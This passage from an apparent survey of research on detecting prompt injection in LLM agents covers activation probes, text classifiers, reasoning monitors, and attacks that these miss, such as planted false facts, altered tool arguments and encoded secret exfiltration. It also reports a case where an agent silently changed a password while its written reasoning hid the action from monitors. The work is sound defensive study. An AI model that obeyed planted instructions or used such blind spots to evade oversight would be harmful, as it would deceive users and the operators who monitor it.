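Training on attacked runs usefully predicted commitment for all three models, and text matched activations or came close. Results from the usual training varied much more, perhaps partly because clean runs made up 29% of the negative examples for Qwen but only 11% for Mistral and 13% for OLMo. In the formula above, this share is the weight on exposure. Mistral's exposure score of 0.282 is far below chance, so its probe usually ranked clean runs as more dangerous than attacked but safe ones.

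This work has a single author and covers three models of about 7 billion parameters on one benchmark. Nobody has independently repeated it. The attackers did not adapt to the monitors. The three steps in each run seem to be checkpoints around a single decision, so a warning two steps ahead may not come two tool calls ahead.

### Why the check on tool names was perfect

Sinha's monitor that checks the name of the proposed tool had an AUROC of 1.000, which the definition of an unsafe run guarantees. A run counts as unsafe if the first call Qwen writes names a tool from a set inferred from the attacker's goal, and the monitor checks that same name.

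Sinha acknowledges that the monitor's result is perfect by definition. The result shows that software can read a tool's name, but an operator has no list tailored to the attacker's goal. The monitor's lead time is also zero, because there is no name to check until Qwen has written the call.

### Putting activations into words

A probe returns only a score, so Sinha also tried a natural-language autoencoder, which describes activations in English. It consists of two models. The verbalizer writes a description of an activation, and the second model tries to reconstruct the activation from that description. Training rewards accurate reconstruction.

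The descriptions were of little use to an auditor. In the yoga case, the descriptions for the two unsafe runs mentioned structured logs and data formats, and keyword rules classified both runs as harmless work. The description for a clean run mentioned a savings balance that appeared nowhere in the task. A classifier trained on descriptions of attacked runs reached an AUROC of only 0.570 for commitment. Using three descriptions per activation raised it to 0.704, still well below the logistic probe's 0.853 on the activations themselves.

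The training objective helps explain the false details because it does not penalize a false claim that leaves the reconstruction unchanged, as Dingeto (2026) argues in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (2026) reports that invented content increased as reconstruction improved in three open models. A description can also identify an activation without conveying what it represents. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites an experiment in which descriptions picked out the right activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, but simple probes were better at classifying the same activations.

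### Detecting that someone added text

A high score for detecting exposure can be misleading. In *When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough*, Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) tested Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that reads screenshots, on 80 recorded web tasks. They added a banner with a malicious instruction to one screenshot in each task, and a probe separated the altered screenshots from clean ones with an AUROC of 0.998.

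They then replaced the instruction with gibberish of the same length, position, font and color. The same probe separated the gibberish from clean screenshots just as well (0.998) and could not distinguish it from the malicious banner (0.489). It was somewhat better at distinguishing malicious banners from harmless instructions (0.718), and it almost always ranked malicious banners above colored rectangles without text (0.990). The probe apparently detected mostly the presence of a banner with writing on it. However, with only 20 test tasks, the margin of error around 0.489 runs from 0.33 to 0.65, and the gibberish kept the attack's punctuation and capitalization.

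Probes for instructions hidden in a page's code or in a tool result were weaker, at 0.705 and 0.771. A classifier that used four simple facts about each step, such as the length of the prompt, reached 1.000 on both. It had to, because one of those facts was how much longer the prompt was than its clean version, and an injection always makes the prompt longer. When the malicious text was compared with harmless additions of similar length, the probe scored the harmless text higher in 70% of the tasks for page code and 85% for tool results.

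In the yoga case, a fair test would compare the planted entry with an equally long entry asking Emma to bring a mat. The detector should react only to the planted one. Li and colleagues designed their controls after seeing the high score and tested them on one model, so the experiment gives reason for caution in interpreting such scores but doesn't prove that other exposure probes rely on the same shortcut.

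### Exposure across eight models

Broader evidence comes from *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States*, by Dong, Liu and colleagues. They collected AgentDojo runs from eight open models, ranging in size from Qwen3.5-2B to the 2.8-trillion-parameter Kimi-K3. They labelled a turn positive if the latest tool result contained an injection, regardless of what the agent did next. They then applied a linear probe to the activations just before the model began its reply.

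On the hardest test, where the environments, attack wordings and system prompts were all absent from training, the probes reached AUROCs of 0.934 to 0.979, with 0.977 for Kimi-K3. These figures are slightly optimistic because Dong and colleagues reported results from the layer that did best on this same test. A probe for Qwen3-8B also reached 0.965 on two other benchmarks without retraining. This makes it unlikely that the probes merely memorized AgentDojo's phrasing, although the tests don't include matched harmless additions like those Li and colleagues used.

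The researchers also investigated what the probes respond to. They wrote 128 possible explanations of the signal, asked each model to judge them on the same inputs, and checked which judgments rose and fell with the probe's score. For Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-27B, the best match was that a tool's output contains a directive about how to respond, which suggests that the probes detect directives. Such probes could also react to legitimate directives, such as the payment instructions in AgentDojo's bank tasks.

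An agent's exposure can be detected without access to that agent. Dong and colleagues fed the logs of other models to Qwen3-8B, and a probe on Qwen3-8B did about as well as each model's own probe. This makes sense because exposure is a fact about the text, which any capable model can read. A business that rents a closed model could therefore monitor exposure by running a small open model on the agent's logs. Commitment also depends on the particular agent, so this result doesn't show that a second model could predict it.

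### A defense that needs only exposure

Despite these strong signals, many of the models obeyed the attacks. Dong and colleagues examined 634 turns in which the probe detected an injection and found two main ways the agents failed. Some never mentioned the risk in their written reasoning, while others recognized it and went ahead anyway.

Their defense, AGRI, places a short warning about injections at the start of the agent's reasoning whenever the probe's score exceeds 0.5, and keeps it there for the next three turns. The table shows its effect on the eight hardest attack settings and on ordinary tasks. The table also includes two simpler methods. One adds a safety reminder after every tool result, and the other uses AGRI's warning without a probe to decide when to add it.

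| Model | Attacks that succeed, no defense | Attacks that succeed, reminder | Attacks that succeed, AGRI | Ordinary tasks completed, no defense | Ordinary tasks completed, constant warning | Ordinary tasks completed, AGRI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 47.2% | 18.2% | 2.9% | 65.6% | 54.3% | 69.1% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 7.7% | 8.5% | 3.2% | 50.7% | 29.2% | 50.0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 43.2% | 7.6% | 3.0% | 93.8% | 82.6% | 88.2% |
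| Qwen3.5-27B | 34.6% | 0.1% | 0.0% | 92.4% | 82.4% | 89.7% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 44.0% | 15.0% | 7.0% | 70.6% | 56.0% | 66.8% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 6.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 91.4% | 91.1% | 91.8% |

The constant warning stopped about as many attacks as AGRI, so the probe's benefit was in keeping the agent useful on ordinary tasks. For Qwen3.5-27B and Gemma-4-31B, the plain reminder already stopped nearly all attacks with little loss of usefulness, so there was little for the probe to improve.

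AGRI works without predicting commitment because an unnecessary warning does little harm to an agent that would have ignored the injection anyway. An unnecessary alarm does more harm if it stops the task. Attacks on the three most resistant models in the study succeeded only 1.6% of the time on average, so a perfect exposure detector that stopped tasks would stop about 60 runs in which the attack would have failed for every one in which it would have succeeded. An operator might accept this for bank transfers, but an attacker could also exploit it by planting text to make the agent stop working.

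### Detecting that a tool call is coming

A probe trained on attacked runs can't use exposure to the attack as a shortcut, but it could still use whether a tool call is coming. In the yoga case, once the calendar listing has arrived, an agent that ignores the planted entry can answer Emma without another tool call, while an agent that obeys it has to call `send_email`. The probe could therefore separate the two without representing whose instruction the call serves.

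Models do encode this kind of information. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, gave six models tasks such as arithmetic, factual questions and tracing computer code, with no attacker involved. They first had each model answer without tools, and labelled the task as needing a tool if the answer was wrong. A probe on the activations before the reply predicted this label on 2,250 new tasks with an AUROC of 0.89 to 0.96.

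The label measures whether the model needs a tool, not whether it will use one. But *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use* (2026) found that simple probes can often detect the intention to call a tool as well, and the tool-need probe by Tatsat and Shater is consistent with this. Sinha cites Sun and colleagues' result as a serious caution for probes trained on attacked and clean runs. The same concern applies to commitment probes unless the safe runs also end in tool calls. The strictest test would compare an email that Emma requested with one requested only in the planted entry.

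A related experiment suggests the concern is justified. *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (Raghav, 2026) studied agents that hold a secret, such as a deployment token, while another agent openly presses them to share it. A probe on Qwen3-32B scored each model call before the agent wrote anything. At a threshold that flagged 5% of calls in conversations where nobody asked for the secret, the probe caught 82% of the calls that leaked the secret. However, it also flagged disclosures that the rules allowed, so it mostly detected that the agent was about to share something.

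As in Sinha's study, training on labelled examples mattered more than access to activations. The probe's AUROC was 0.98, compared with 0.96 for a classifier that counted words and 0.75 for a language model that read the conversation without such training. The warning also came late, since Raghav found the probe only modestly accurate at predicting a leak in the current or next round and weak at predicting whether the agent would ever leak.

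### When the agent commits

A model may represent an attack well before it settles on a response. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026) looked for this within a single pass through the layers of Qwen3-4B in *Where Do LLMs Decide to Break the Rules?* A probe distinguished attacks from harmless questions with at least 80% accuracy at every layer. For prompts that the model sometimes obeyed and sometimes resisted, the researchers then replaced the activation at the end of the prompt with the average from runs in which the model resisted. Doing this at layer 24 of 36 raised the resistance rate from 57% to 93%, while no replacement up to layer 16 changed the rate by more than 9 percentage points.

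In all five models tested, the layers with the strongest effect lay between 63% and 91% of the way through. Sinha's layers, at just over 70%, fall within that range. But most of these attacks were in the user's own message. For instructions hidden in retrieved documents, replacing the activation with the average from resistant runs worked no better than replacing it with random numbers of the same overall size. It is therefore less certain where an agent like Emma's commits to obeying an attack.

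Agents that write out their reasoning may also commit after they have processed the whole prompt. Jia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Window Is in the Reasoning*, replayed AgentDojo runs up to the point where the agent had received the planted text, then let it continue several times from there. If p(s) is the chance that the agent obeys in situation s, and ȳ is the average over all situations, the share of the outcome that is settled at this point is

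V = Var[p(s)] / (ȳ(1 − ȳ))

V is 1 if each situation always leads to the same outcome, and 0 if the agent has the same probability of obeying in all of them. If the agent obeys 90% of the time in half the situations and 10% of the time in the other half, V is 0.16 / 0.25, or 0.64.

For Qwen3-8B, V was 0.91 without written reasoning and 0.62 with it. On the travel tasks, reasoning lowered it from 0.90 to 0.35. No monitor that stops reading at the planted text can predict the remainder, whether it uses activations or words. Sinha's Qwen model wrote no long reasoning and always gave the same output for the same prompt, which made its commitment unusually predictable. Reasoning reduced successful attacks on Qwen3-8B from 42% to 32% but raised them on Gemini 2.5 Flash from 62% to 80%, so it did not reliably make agents safer.

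An agent sometimes obeys planted text in the same step in which it reads it. Without reasoning, Qwen3-8B did this in 29% of the bank-environment runs in which it obeyed, and a monitor would have no earlier tool call to examine in those runs. When the agent does reason, the outcome is settled gradually. In the bank environment, 66% of the outcome was settled when the agent read the planted text, 78% after the first 30% of the reasoning, and 87% after 70%.

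Here too, activations gave no earlier warning than text. Jia and colleagues found no reliable difference between probes and text classifiers in the first fifth of the reasoning. Language models that read the reasoning varied more in how well they predicted. GPT-4o and a non-reasoning version of DeepSeek fell well short of the best possible prediction, while stronger models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.8 usually came close.

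A monitor that reads the agent's reasoning can still fail when the agent never writes down what it is about to do. In one banking run, the agent reasoned about a missing bill and concluded that the user's message might be a test. It then changed the account password, as the attacker wanted, without ever mentioning a password in its reasoning. All six language models that read the first half of this reasoning gave it a score near zero.

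Jia and colleagues' lookahead method caught this case. It pauses the agent partway through its reasoning, generates several possible continuations and has a language model judge the tool calls in them. With GPT-5 as the judge, lookahead came within 0.01 to 0.04 of the best possible AUROC, even though nobody told GPT-5 what the planted instruction was. With GPT-4o, it fell short by 0.17 to 0.38, because GPT-4o often couldn't distinguish planted calls from requested ones. Each check requires several extra runs of the agent. If obeying the planted instruction takes more than one turn, the calls also have to run in a safe copy of the environment, which is hard to build for an agent that works on the open web.

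## Attacks that internal monitoring misses

An agent that obeys a planted instruction departs from its original task, as when it sets out to answer Emma and ends up emailing a stranger. An attacker can also leave the task alone and corrupt the facts the agent relies on. Suppose the planted calendar entry contains no instruction, only a false time for the yoga class. The agent looks up the class as usual and tells Emma the wrong time. Its activations may look entirely normal, because the model processed the entry like any other.

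### Honest mistakes from false data

In *Beyond Instruction Override*, Zhang, Bertran and colleagues (2026) built 90 cases in which planted text corrupts the task in progress instead of replacing it. In one case, the user asks the agent to settle a dispute over a damaged item and to take the refund amount from the platform's order record. The authorized refund in that record is $899.99, but the buyer's evidence includes a claim for $1,074.99.

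The researchers wrote up to six kinds of attack text for each case, all aimed at the same harmful result. One kind gives an order ("Issue a refund of $1,074.99"). Another states a false fact ("The authorized refund total is $1,074.99"). A third misinterprets a true fact, for example claiming that the displayed $899.99 leaves out a repair allowance.

Without a defense, orders succeeded in 15.0% of runs on average across five models, false facts in 18.6% and false interpretations in 12.4%. When the researchers added a defense that uses a language model to remove suspicious text from tool results, orders succeeded in only 2.4% of runs, but false facts succeeded in 12.1% and false interpretations in 9.5%. In a closer look at two of the models, the defense completely removed 78% to 85% of the orders but only 26% to 34% of the false facts and false interpretations. The gap persisted after the researchers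 reworded the attacks to make them harder to detect.

This defense reads text, and Zhang and colleagues did not test an internal monitor. Monitoring activations would plausibly miss the same attacks, but this is an inference. Dong and colleagues found that probes for planted instructions seem to respond to directives, and a false refund total contains none. An anomaly detector would also have little to detect, because refund amounts normally differ from case to case.

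The false yoga time is even harder to detect. Zhang and colleagues count planted text as an attack only when its source has no authority over the decision, as in the example of the buyer and the refund. But Emma's calendar is the proper place to look up her class, so only independent evidence, such as the studio's website, could expose the error.

A lie detector for models would not catch an agent that has accepted the buyer's figure, because the agent believes the figure. *Telling FIBS* (2026) aims its probes at statements that the model believes to be false, and *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) argues for the same restriction. Screening the text for odd wording can backfire. *TriShieldRAG* (2026), which concerns systems that answer questions from retrieved documents, reports that a filter for improbable text did worse than chance at finding planted false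 passages, because a language model had written them fluently.

Some evidence suggests, however, that internal monitoring can detect attacks that use poisoned documents. *RevPRAG* (2024) found that activations in Mistral-7B and Llama2-7B differed visibly between correct answers and answers based on poisoned documents. *When Context Bites* (2026) reports that a model under such an attack concentrates its attention on the poisoned documents, whereas it normally spreads attention across all the relevant ones.

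These signals may not carry over to agents. RevPRAG used general-knowledge questions, whose answers a model may already know, so the difference could reflect a conflict between the document and what the model learned in training. No such conflict arises over the time of Emma's class, because the model didn't learn it in training. An agent that correctly relies on a single order record would probably concentrate its attention too.

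### Harm outside the model

Suppose Emma asks an agent to email a meeting summary to a client, and the agent calls `send_email` with the right address and text. An intruder controls the server behind the mail tool. The server sends the summary to both the client and the intruder, then returns the usual confirmation.

If a tool server secretly copies data but otherwise behaves normally, the model reads and writes the same tokens as it would with an honest server, so its activations are the same too. Any detector that reads only those activations must give both runs the same score, however well trained it is. Detecting the copying requires other information, such as a log of the server's network traffic.

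The claim that an internal monitor would miss an attack through a compromised tool server is hypothetical. It follows from how a model computes its activations, but there seems to be no published test of it. Researchers often exclude such attacks by assumption. Zhang and colleagues, for example, assume that the tools are trustworthy.

A malicious tool can also attack through text that the model does read. In 50 of the 98 cases in *Same Payload, Different Channel* (2026), the attacker hides instructions in a tool's description. The agent never runs that tool, but the description leads it to call a legitimate tool with arguments the attacker chose. An internal monitor might detect this attack, because the description enters the context and affects the activations.

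### Probes trained on harmless runs

Even when an attack alters the activations, a monitor may not have learned to recognize the change. Bhandari and Lingthep tested this with probes for wrong tool calls in *Do Benign-Trained Hidden-State Probes Detect Tool Errors Under Adversarial Conditions?* (November 2026). They ran Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen2.5-14B and the 9-billion-parameter GLM-4.6V-Flash on 96 of AgentDojo's 97 user tasks. They counted a step as wrong if its tool calls differed from the benchmark's reference calls in number, order, tool or arguments.

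The probes learned to separate right steps from wrong ones using only runs without an attack. They then scored steps from other tasks under four conditions: no attack, prompt injection, system override and tool poisoning. The paper does not describe these attacks in detail, so the differences between them are hard to interpret.

Bhandari and Lingthep compared the probes with three measures of the model's uncertainty that don't use activations. The first is token entropy, which is high when the model spreads its probability over many possible next tokens while it writes the call. The second is the average log-probability of the tokens it wrote, and its AUROC was always within 0.014 of entropy's. The third is repeated sampling, with four tries per step. The table gives the AUROC for detecting wrong calls, excluding steps in which the model failed to make a call.

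| Model | Condition | Probe | Token entropy | Repeated sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 9B | No attack | 0.699 | 0.718 | 0.650 |
| GLM 9B | Prompt injection | 0.676 | 0.723 | 0.650 |
| GLM 9B | System override | 0.621 | 0.711 | 0.742 |
| GLM 9B | Tool poisoning | 0.711 | 0.733 | 0.721 |
| Qwen 7B | No attack | 0.621 | 0.799 | 0.704 |
| Qwen 7B | Prompt injection | 0.642 | 0.819 | 0.750 |
| Qwen 7B | System override | 0.575 | 0.782 | 0.645 |
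| Qwen 7B | Tool poisoning | 0.642 | 0.799 | 0.726 |
| Qwen 14B | No attack | 0.695 | 0.736 | 0.677 |
| Qwen 14B | Prompt injection | 0.702 | 0.763 | 0.718 |
| Qwen 14B | System override | 0.431 | 0.758 | 0.730 |
| Qwen 14B | Tool poisoning | 0.731 | 0.759 | 0.673 |

Prompt injection and tool poisoning barely affected the probes, which were mediocre even without an attack. The system override lowered the performance of all three probes. On Qwen 14B, the probe did worse than chance, ranking correct calls as riskier than incorrect ones more often than not. Entropy remained effective in the same runs and outperformed the probe in every comparison.

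The statistical support is narrower than it appears from the table. Of 72 comparisons between the probes and the other measures, six remained significant after a correction for multiple testing, all for Qwen 14B under the system override. With a different method of estimating uncertainty, 22 were significant. Neither method tests whether the override lowered the probe's score, because both compare detectors within one condition.

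The probes also read only the last layer, although Yeats and colleagues found that middle to late layers work best for detecting wrong tool calls. Most probes covered a single step of the tasks, so they learned from at most 77 examples, each with thousands of features. The precision scores in the paper suggest that most calls were wrong even without an attack, so much of the test concerns ordinary errors by small models. A better probe might have withstood the override, but an operator can't assume that a probe fitted on harmless runs will work under attack.

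### Prompts from an unfamiliar source

Attacks also differ from one another, and ordinary tests can hide how much that matters. *Looking Inside*, from the AI-agent security company Zenity Labs, presents a logistic probe that classifies prompts as malicious or harmless from the activations of Llama-3.1-8B. "Malicious" covers harmful requests, jailbreaks, attempts to extract secrets, and prompt injection. Fomin (2026), who assembled 18 public datasets with about 105,000 prompts, gives the full account in *When Benchmarks Lie*.

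When the training and test prompts came from the same datasets, the probe's AUROC was 0.996. Fomin then left out one dataset at a time, trained on the rest and tested on the missing one, and the AUROC fell to 0.912. With probes for three other models, it fell from at least 0.998 to between 0.829 and 0.920.

Eleven of the datasets contain only malicious or only harmless prompts, so a probe can do well just by recognizing which dataset a prompt comes from. A separate classifier identified the source dataset from the activations 89% of the time. Part of the measured drop may come from pooling the scores of many separately trained probes, whose scales could differ. But accuracy also fell on individual datasets, by as much as 25 percentage points.

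When tested on a dataset left out of its training, the Llama probe caught 99% of the prompt injections in InjecAgent, which plants instructions in tool results, but only 71% of those in LLMail, which plants them in emails. Fomin also tried a detector that compares a prompt's Mahalanobis distances to the average malicious prompt and the average harmless one. It caught only 34% of the LLMail attacks. Seven standard remedies for this kind of problem changed accuracy by between −1.75 and +0.7 points, so none came close to closing the gap.

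Liu's results with PIGuard show that text classifiers have the same weakness. None of these tests includes an adversary who targets the monitor itself, and such an adversary can defeat activation monitors.

### Legitimate tasks that look unusual

An operator could lower the threshold to catch more unfamiliar attacks. But a legitimate task can be just as unfamiliar, such as the first flight Emma asks her assistant to book. The detector may flag that task too, just as harmless Swahili conversations were flagged in the study by Feng and colleagues.

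Fomin's data include harmless emails from the energy company Enron. The probe flagged about 0.8% of these emails when its training data contained other Enron emails, and 17.4% when it contained none. The best threshold ranged from 0.01 for some datasets to 0.73 for another, so an operator who tunes the threshold on one kind of traffic may get a very different error rate on another.

The next table shows the downside of a lower threshold. Fomin set the probe's threshold to match the false-positive rate of each of three text-based alternatives. All the probe's results are for datasets left out of its training. Llama Guard is Meta's classifier for unsafe content.

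| False-positive rate | Indirect injections the probe caught | Alternative | Indirect injections the alternative caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4% | 20.5% | Prompt Guard 2 | 37.3% |
| 3.0% | 60.4% | Llama Guard | 27.4% |
| 4.4% | 64.9% | Llama-3.1-8B as judge | 7.1% |

The probe did best when Fomin allowed more false alarms, but at the strictest setting the text classifier caught nearly twice as many attacks as the probe. If one prompt in 10,000 were an attack, switching the probe from the strictest setting to the looser one would triple its detection rate but raise false alarms per caught attack from about 200 to about 500. The judge's low score depends on its instructions, since giving it three examples raised its detection rate to 46% at a false-positive rate of 3.5%. Zenity Labs concludes that the probe raises too many false alarms to work alone.

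Kale and Vishwanath (2026), in *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, examined false alarms in agents. They trained probes for six open models using the method of Dong and colleagues, and matched each attack with several harmless cases. One case, which they call a clean twin, was the same moment in a run without planted text. Another contained a harmless notice formatted like the attack, and a third contained an instruction meant for a human reader, such as a request to bring a laptop to a workshop.

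They then trained a second set of probes with clean twins and harmless notices among the negative examples. The table gives the median share of cases flagged at the default threshold of 0.5. In the tests on new applications, the probes were trained on two of AgentDojo's four environments and tested on the other two.

| Case | Familiar applications, standard probe | Familiar applications, retrained probe | New applications, standard probe | New applications, retrained probe |
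|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean twin | 80% | 17% | 70% | 6% |
| Harmless notice in attack formatting | 98% | 11% | 94% | 10% |
| Harmless instruction to a person | 90% | 33% | 82% | 15% |
| Attack without special formatting | 98% | 96% | 95% | 58% |

The standard probes flagged most of the harmless cases. A classifier given only the position in the conversation and the text lengths reached an AUROC of 0.91 to 0.98 on the usual test, which supports Li and colleagues' warning about such scores. Retraining removed most of the false alarms, but in new applications the retrained probes missed far more of the attacks that had no special formatting.

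A stricter threshold hides much of the difference between the retrained and standard probes. Kale and Vishwanath set each threshold to flag 1% of normal tool results from the training applications and counted only attacks that had fooled the agent. In new applications, the retrained probe caught a median of 82% of these attacks and the standard probe 80%. When the thresholds were reset on the new application's own traffic, the standard probe caught 87% and the retrained probe 74%. The right threshold and training data therefore depend on where the operator uses the monitor.

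### Refitting after a model change

A detector built for one model becomes unreliable or unusable when that model is replaced. Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 features in each layer, while the Qwen2.5-VL-7B model that Li and colleagues studied has 3,584, so a probe built for one cannot take the other's activations as input. Two models with the same number of features may still use them differently, because training does not tie a particular feature to a particular meaning.

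An update to the same model can cause smaller changes that still matter. Suppose it shifts the average of each of 4,096 independent Gaussian features by a quarter of a standard deviation. Together, the shifts move a typical activation by 16 standard deviations. A Mahalanobis detector with its threshold set for 1% false alarms would flag about two thirds of harmless cases. Such a broad shift may hardly affect a probe, because a probe depends on a single direction. But if the update rotated the attack direction by 60 degrees, the old probe would detect only half the signal.

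These figures are illustrative, and neither Fomin nor Kale and Vishwanath tested an old detector on an updated model. Fomin's results show that refitting may not be enough. Probes fitted to each model on the same data, which excluded InjecAgent, caught 98.9% of the InjecAgent attacks on Llama-3.1-8B and none on Qwen-3.5-2B. On Llama-3.3-70B, they caught 29% at one layer and 65% at another. After changing models, the operator therefore has to choose the layer again, fit the detector to new activations, reset the threshold and repeat the tests.

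### Access to the activations

Internal monitoring requires access to the model's activations, which customers of closed models usually lack. Providers can run probes on their own models, and Kale and Vishwanath note that Anthropic does so to detect prompt injection in tool outputs across many of its products. Customers may benefit from these probes, but they probably can't refit them to their own tools or choose their own thresholds.

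Fomin suggests running a small open model alongside the closed one and probing the open one. Zenity's system does this with Llama-3.1-8B, which processes the prompt whatever model powers the agent. As in the test by Dong and colleagues, the second model can detect exposure, but its activations don't show how the agent's own model responded. The second model also has to run on everything it checks, whereas a probe on the agent's own model reuses computation the agent already does.

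## Attacks that tool-call monitoring misses

A business that rents a closed model can still monitor every tool call its agent makes. But a harmful call can look normal, a series of calls that are each acceptable can together leak information, and an agent can do damage without calling any tool. Internal monitoring could help with some of these attacks, though researchers have tested it on only a few.

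### The right tool with the wrong arguments

In the yoga case, any email is suspicious. Suppose instead that Emma asks her assistant to email a client the summary of a meeting, and that someone has planted text in the meeting notes. The text might give the attacker's address as the client's new one, or it might leave the address unchanged and get the agent to add a line asking the client to pay future invoices into a new account. Either way, the agent reads the notes and calls `send_email`, as the task requires.

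*CounterSteer* (2026) calls this parameter manipulation, as opposed to an attack that makes the agent call a tool the attacker chose. The table compares several kinds of check on both types of attack.

| Check | Address changed to a stranger's | Line added to the email |
|---|---|---|
| List of unsafe tools | Misses it, unless the list blocks all email | Misses it, unless the list blocks all email |
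| Only tools that the request mentions | Misses it | Misses it |
| Usual order of calls | Misses it | Misses it |
| List of approved recipients | Catches it | Misses it |
| Address must match the one in Emma's request | Catches it, if she gave one | Misses it |
| Address must not come from untrusted data | Catches it, if the notes count as untrusted | Misses it |
| Emma approves every email | Catches it, if she notices | Catches it, if she reads the text |

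A list of approved recipients would not stop the attacker from sending one client's summary to another client on the list. A rule about the source of the email's text would not work either, because even a legitimate summary of the notes has to come from the notes.

A tool call is easiest to check when the user has stated the correct values. In an attack from *VIGIL* (2026), a file-reading tool returns a fake system notice that exact payment amounts are blocked, with instructions to use a different recipient and amount. If the user specified the original recipient and amount, ordinary software can compare them with the call. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026) describes a harder case, in which the user asks the agent to send a colleague half the cost of a team dinner and a planted "Correction" changes the total. The agent uses the right tool and recipient, but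 the user's request contains no amount to compare with the call.

Some agents have only one tool, so a monitor can't detect an attack from the tool's name. The agent in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026), for example, works entirely through a command line. The attacker plants instructions to find files that typically hold passwords and upload their contents to a remote server. Harmless and harmful commands both go through the same tool, so a monitor has to interpret the commands themselves to tell them apart.

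Monitors that read a tool call's arguments can still miss small changes to them. Zavrak's graph network detected the attack in only 37% of the 57 sessions where an attacker had falsified nothing but the arguments. Zavrak attributes the misses to the embedding, which barely changes when one file path or identifier is replaced, so the call stays within normal variation. With so few sessions, sampling error alone would allow a true detection rate between about 25% and 50%.

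Nobody seems to have measured how well a probe detects tool-call arguments that an attacker has changed. Sinha's study left out this case. Bhandari and Lingthep counted wrong arguments as errors, but their results do not separate values planted by an attacker from the model's own mistakes.

Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Readable Before Actionable*, offer indirect evidence that activations contain information useful for detecting these attacks. They gave Qwen2.5-7B the same command, such as a sum to calculate, either as a request to carry out or as text to summarize. A probe of its activations distinguished the two cases with an AUROC of 0.924, even when quotation marks appeared with requests in training but with text to summarize in testing. A classifier that used only lengths, punctuation and format scored about 0.51, close to chance.

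They then computed the average difference in activations between the two cases and reduced the model's activations along that direction while it wrote tool calls. The model's use of malicious arguments fell from 88.2% to 12.4%, while its accuracy on harmless arguments fell only from 92.5% to 91.2%. This shows that changing the activations can prevent the attack, but it doesn't show that reading them can detect it. The probe may also have relied on whether the user asked for an action or a summary. Directions learned from one source of planted text, such as tool results, worked poorly on others, so the intervention may need refitting for each source.

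### Secrets disguised in an argument

An attacker who wants a password can tell the agent to disguise it before sending. A filter that searches outgoing emails for the password will then miss it. But the model still has to produce the disguised text, and *MIRAGE* (Revankar, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) looked for signs of this in the model's activations.

A logistic probe was trained on eight families of encoding and tested on a ninth, with each family left out in turn. Its average AUROC was between 0.975 and 1.000 on eight open models, while a text filter that looks for improbable wording reached only 0.518. The result suggests that the probe learned something common to different encodings and could detect new ones.

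In a control experiment, the same Qwen model read the finished text, and a probe on those activations reached 0.903, compared with 0.997 for the probe used during writing. Revankar and colleagues conclude that the signal comes from the act of encoding. However, some of the gap may come from the instruction to encode the response, which the model had read when writing but not in the control.

The probe's false alarms on harmless encoding tasks, such as explaining how an encoding works, depended heavily on the model:

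| Model | Average AUROC on new encodings | Harmless encoding tasks flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-7B | 0.997 | 0% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.975 | 18.8% |
| Phi-3.5 | 1.000 | 100% |

An AUROC applies only to the cases in the test. On Phi-3.5, the probe perfectly separated disguised secrets from ordinary text, but it flagged every harmless task that involved encoding. These false alarms would matter little for Emma's office assistant but a lot for a programming agent, which routinely handles encoded data. Even the 0% rate for Qwen-7B is uncertain, because with 46 test scenarios the true rate could be about 6%.

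Revankar and colleagues attribute these false alarms to the models. They argue that Phi-3.5 represents harmless and covert encoding too similarly for any linear probe to separate them. Their evidence includes a two-dimensional plot in which the two groups overlap, but the groups might separate in other dimensions. Training a probe with harmless encoding tasks as negative examples would be a better test. For Mistral, recalibrating with 200 harmless explanations reduced false alarms to about 5%.

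Another test used a Qwen-7B agent with five tools and passwords in its system prompt. The model refused in 27 of 81 attacks. In another 31, it encoded the secret itself, and the probe caught every one. In the other 23, it had a tool such as a Python interpreter encode the secret, so the probe had no encoding by the model to detect. Reading the same direction in the activations just before the reply caught 19 of these 23.

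The two readings therefore caught 50 of the 54 attacks that the model did not refuse. The paper's total is 69 of 81, which must include 19 refused attempts. The second reading may also cause false alarms. Revankar and colleagues describe it as a sign of whether the model will encode something itself or use a tool, and a programmer may have good reasons to ask the model to use a tool.

Unlike most studies of internal monitoring, this one included attackers who tried to evade the probe. None of the 120 prompts written for this purpose both kept the probe's score below the threshold and produced a secret that the attacker could decode. An automated search for evasive text lowered the score but also destroyed the encoding. Revankar and colleagues do not claim that evasion is impossible and did not test an attacker who retrains the model.

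### Detecting credential theft before any output

In *Caught in the Act(ivation)*, two of the same researchers (Chauhan and Revankar, 2026) tried to detect attacks even earlier, before the model had written anything. They looked for signs that it was about to reveal a credential, such as a password or an access key. In each of the last few layers, they measured the Mahalanobis distance between the activations at the end of the prompt and those from harmless prompts. A small neural network trained on labelled attacks combined these distances into one score, which makes the method part anomaly detector and part probe.

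On Qwen-7B, the method Chauhan and Revankar tested reached an AUROC of 0.998 with a false-positive rate of 1.5%. The best of four methods that read the finished text reached an AUROC of 0.90. On a mix of public benchmarks, Chauhan and Revankar's method caught 88% of attacks at the same false-positive rate. They warn that the results may not carry over to ordinary use because they knew where the credentials were in each prompt.

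The study covers secrets revealed in the agent's replies but not those passed through tool-call arguments. Chauhan and Revankar call this omission a severe blind spot because real agents mostly use credentials in tool calls. A monitor that reads activations before any output might well detect leaks through tool calls too, but the study did not test this.

Tool-call monitors could use another of their methods, which plants fake credentials in the prompt and raises an alarm if one of them leaves. Suppose that the prompt contains m real credentials and k fake ones, that the attacker steals one at random, and that the filter misses a share β of the fakes that leak. Then the chance of an alarm is

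P(alarm) = k/(m + k) × (1 − β)

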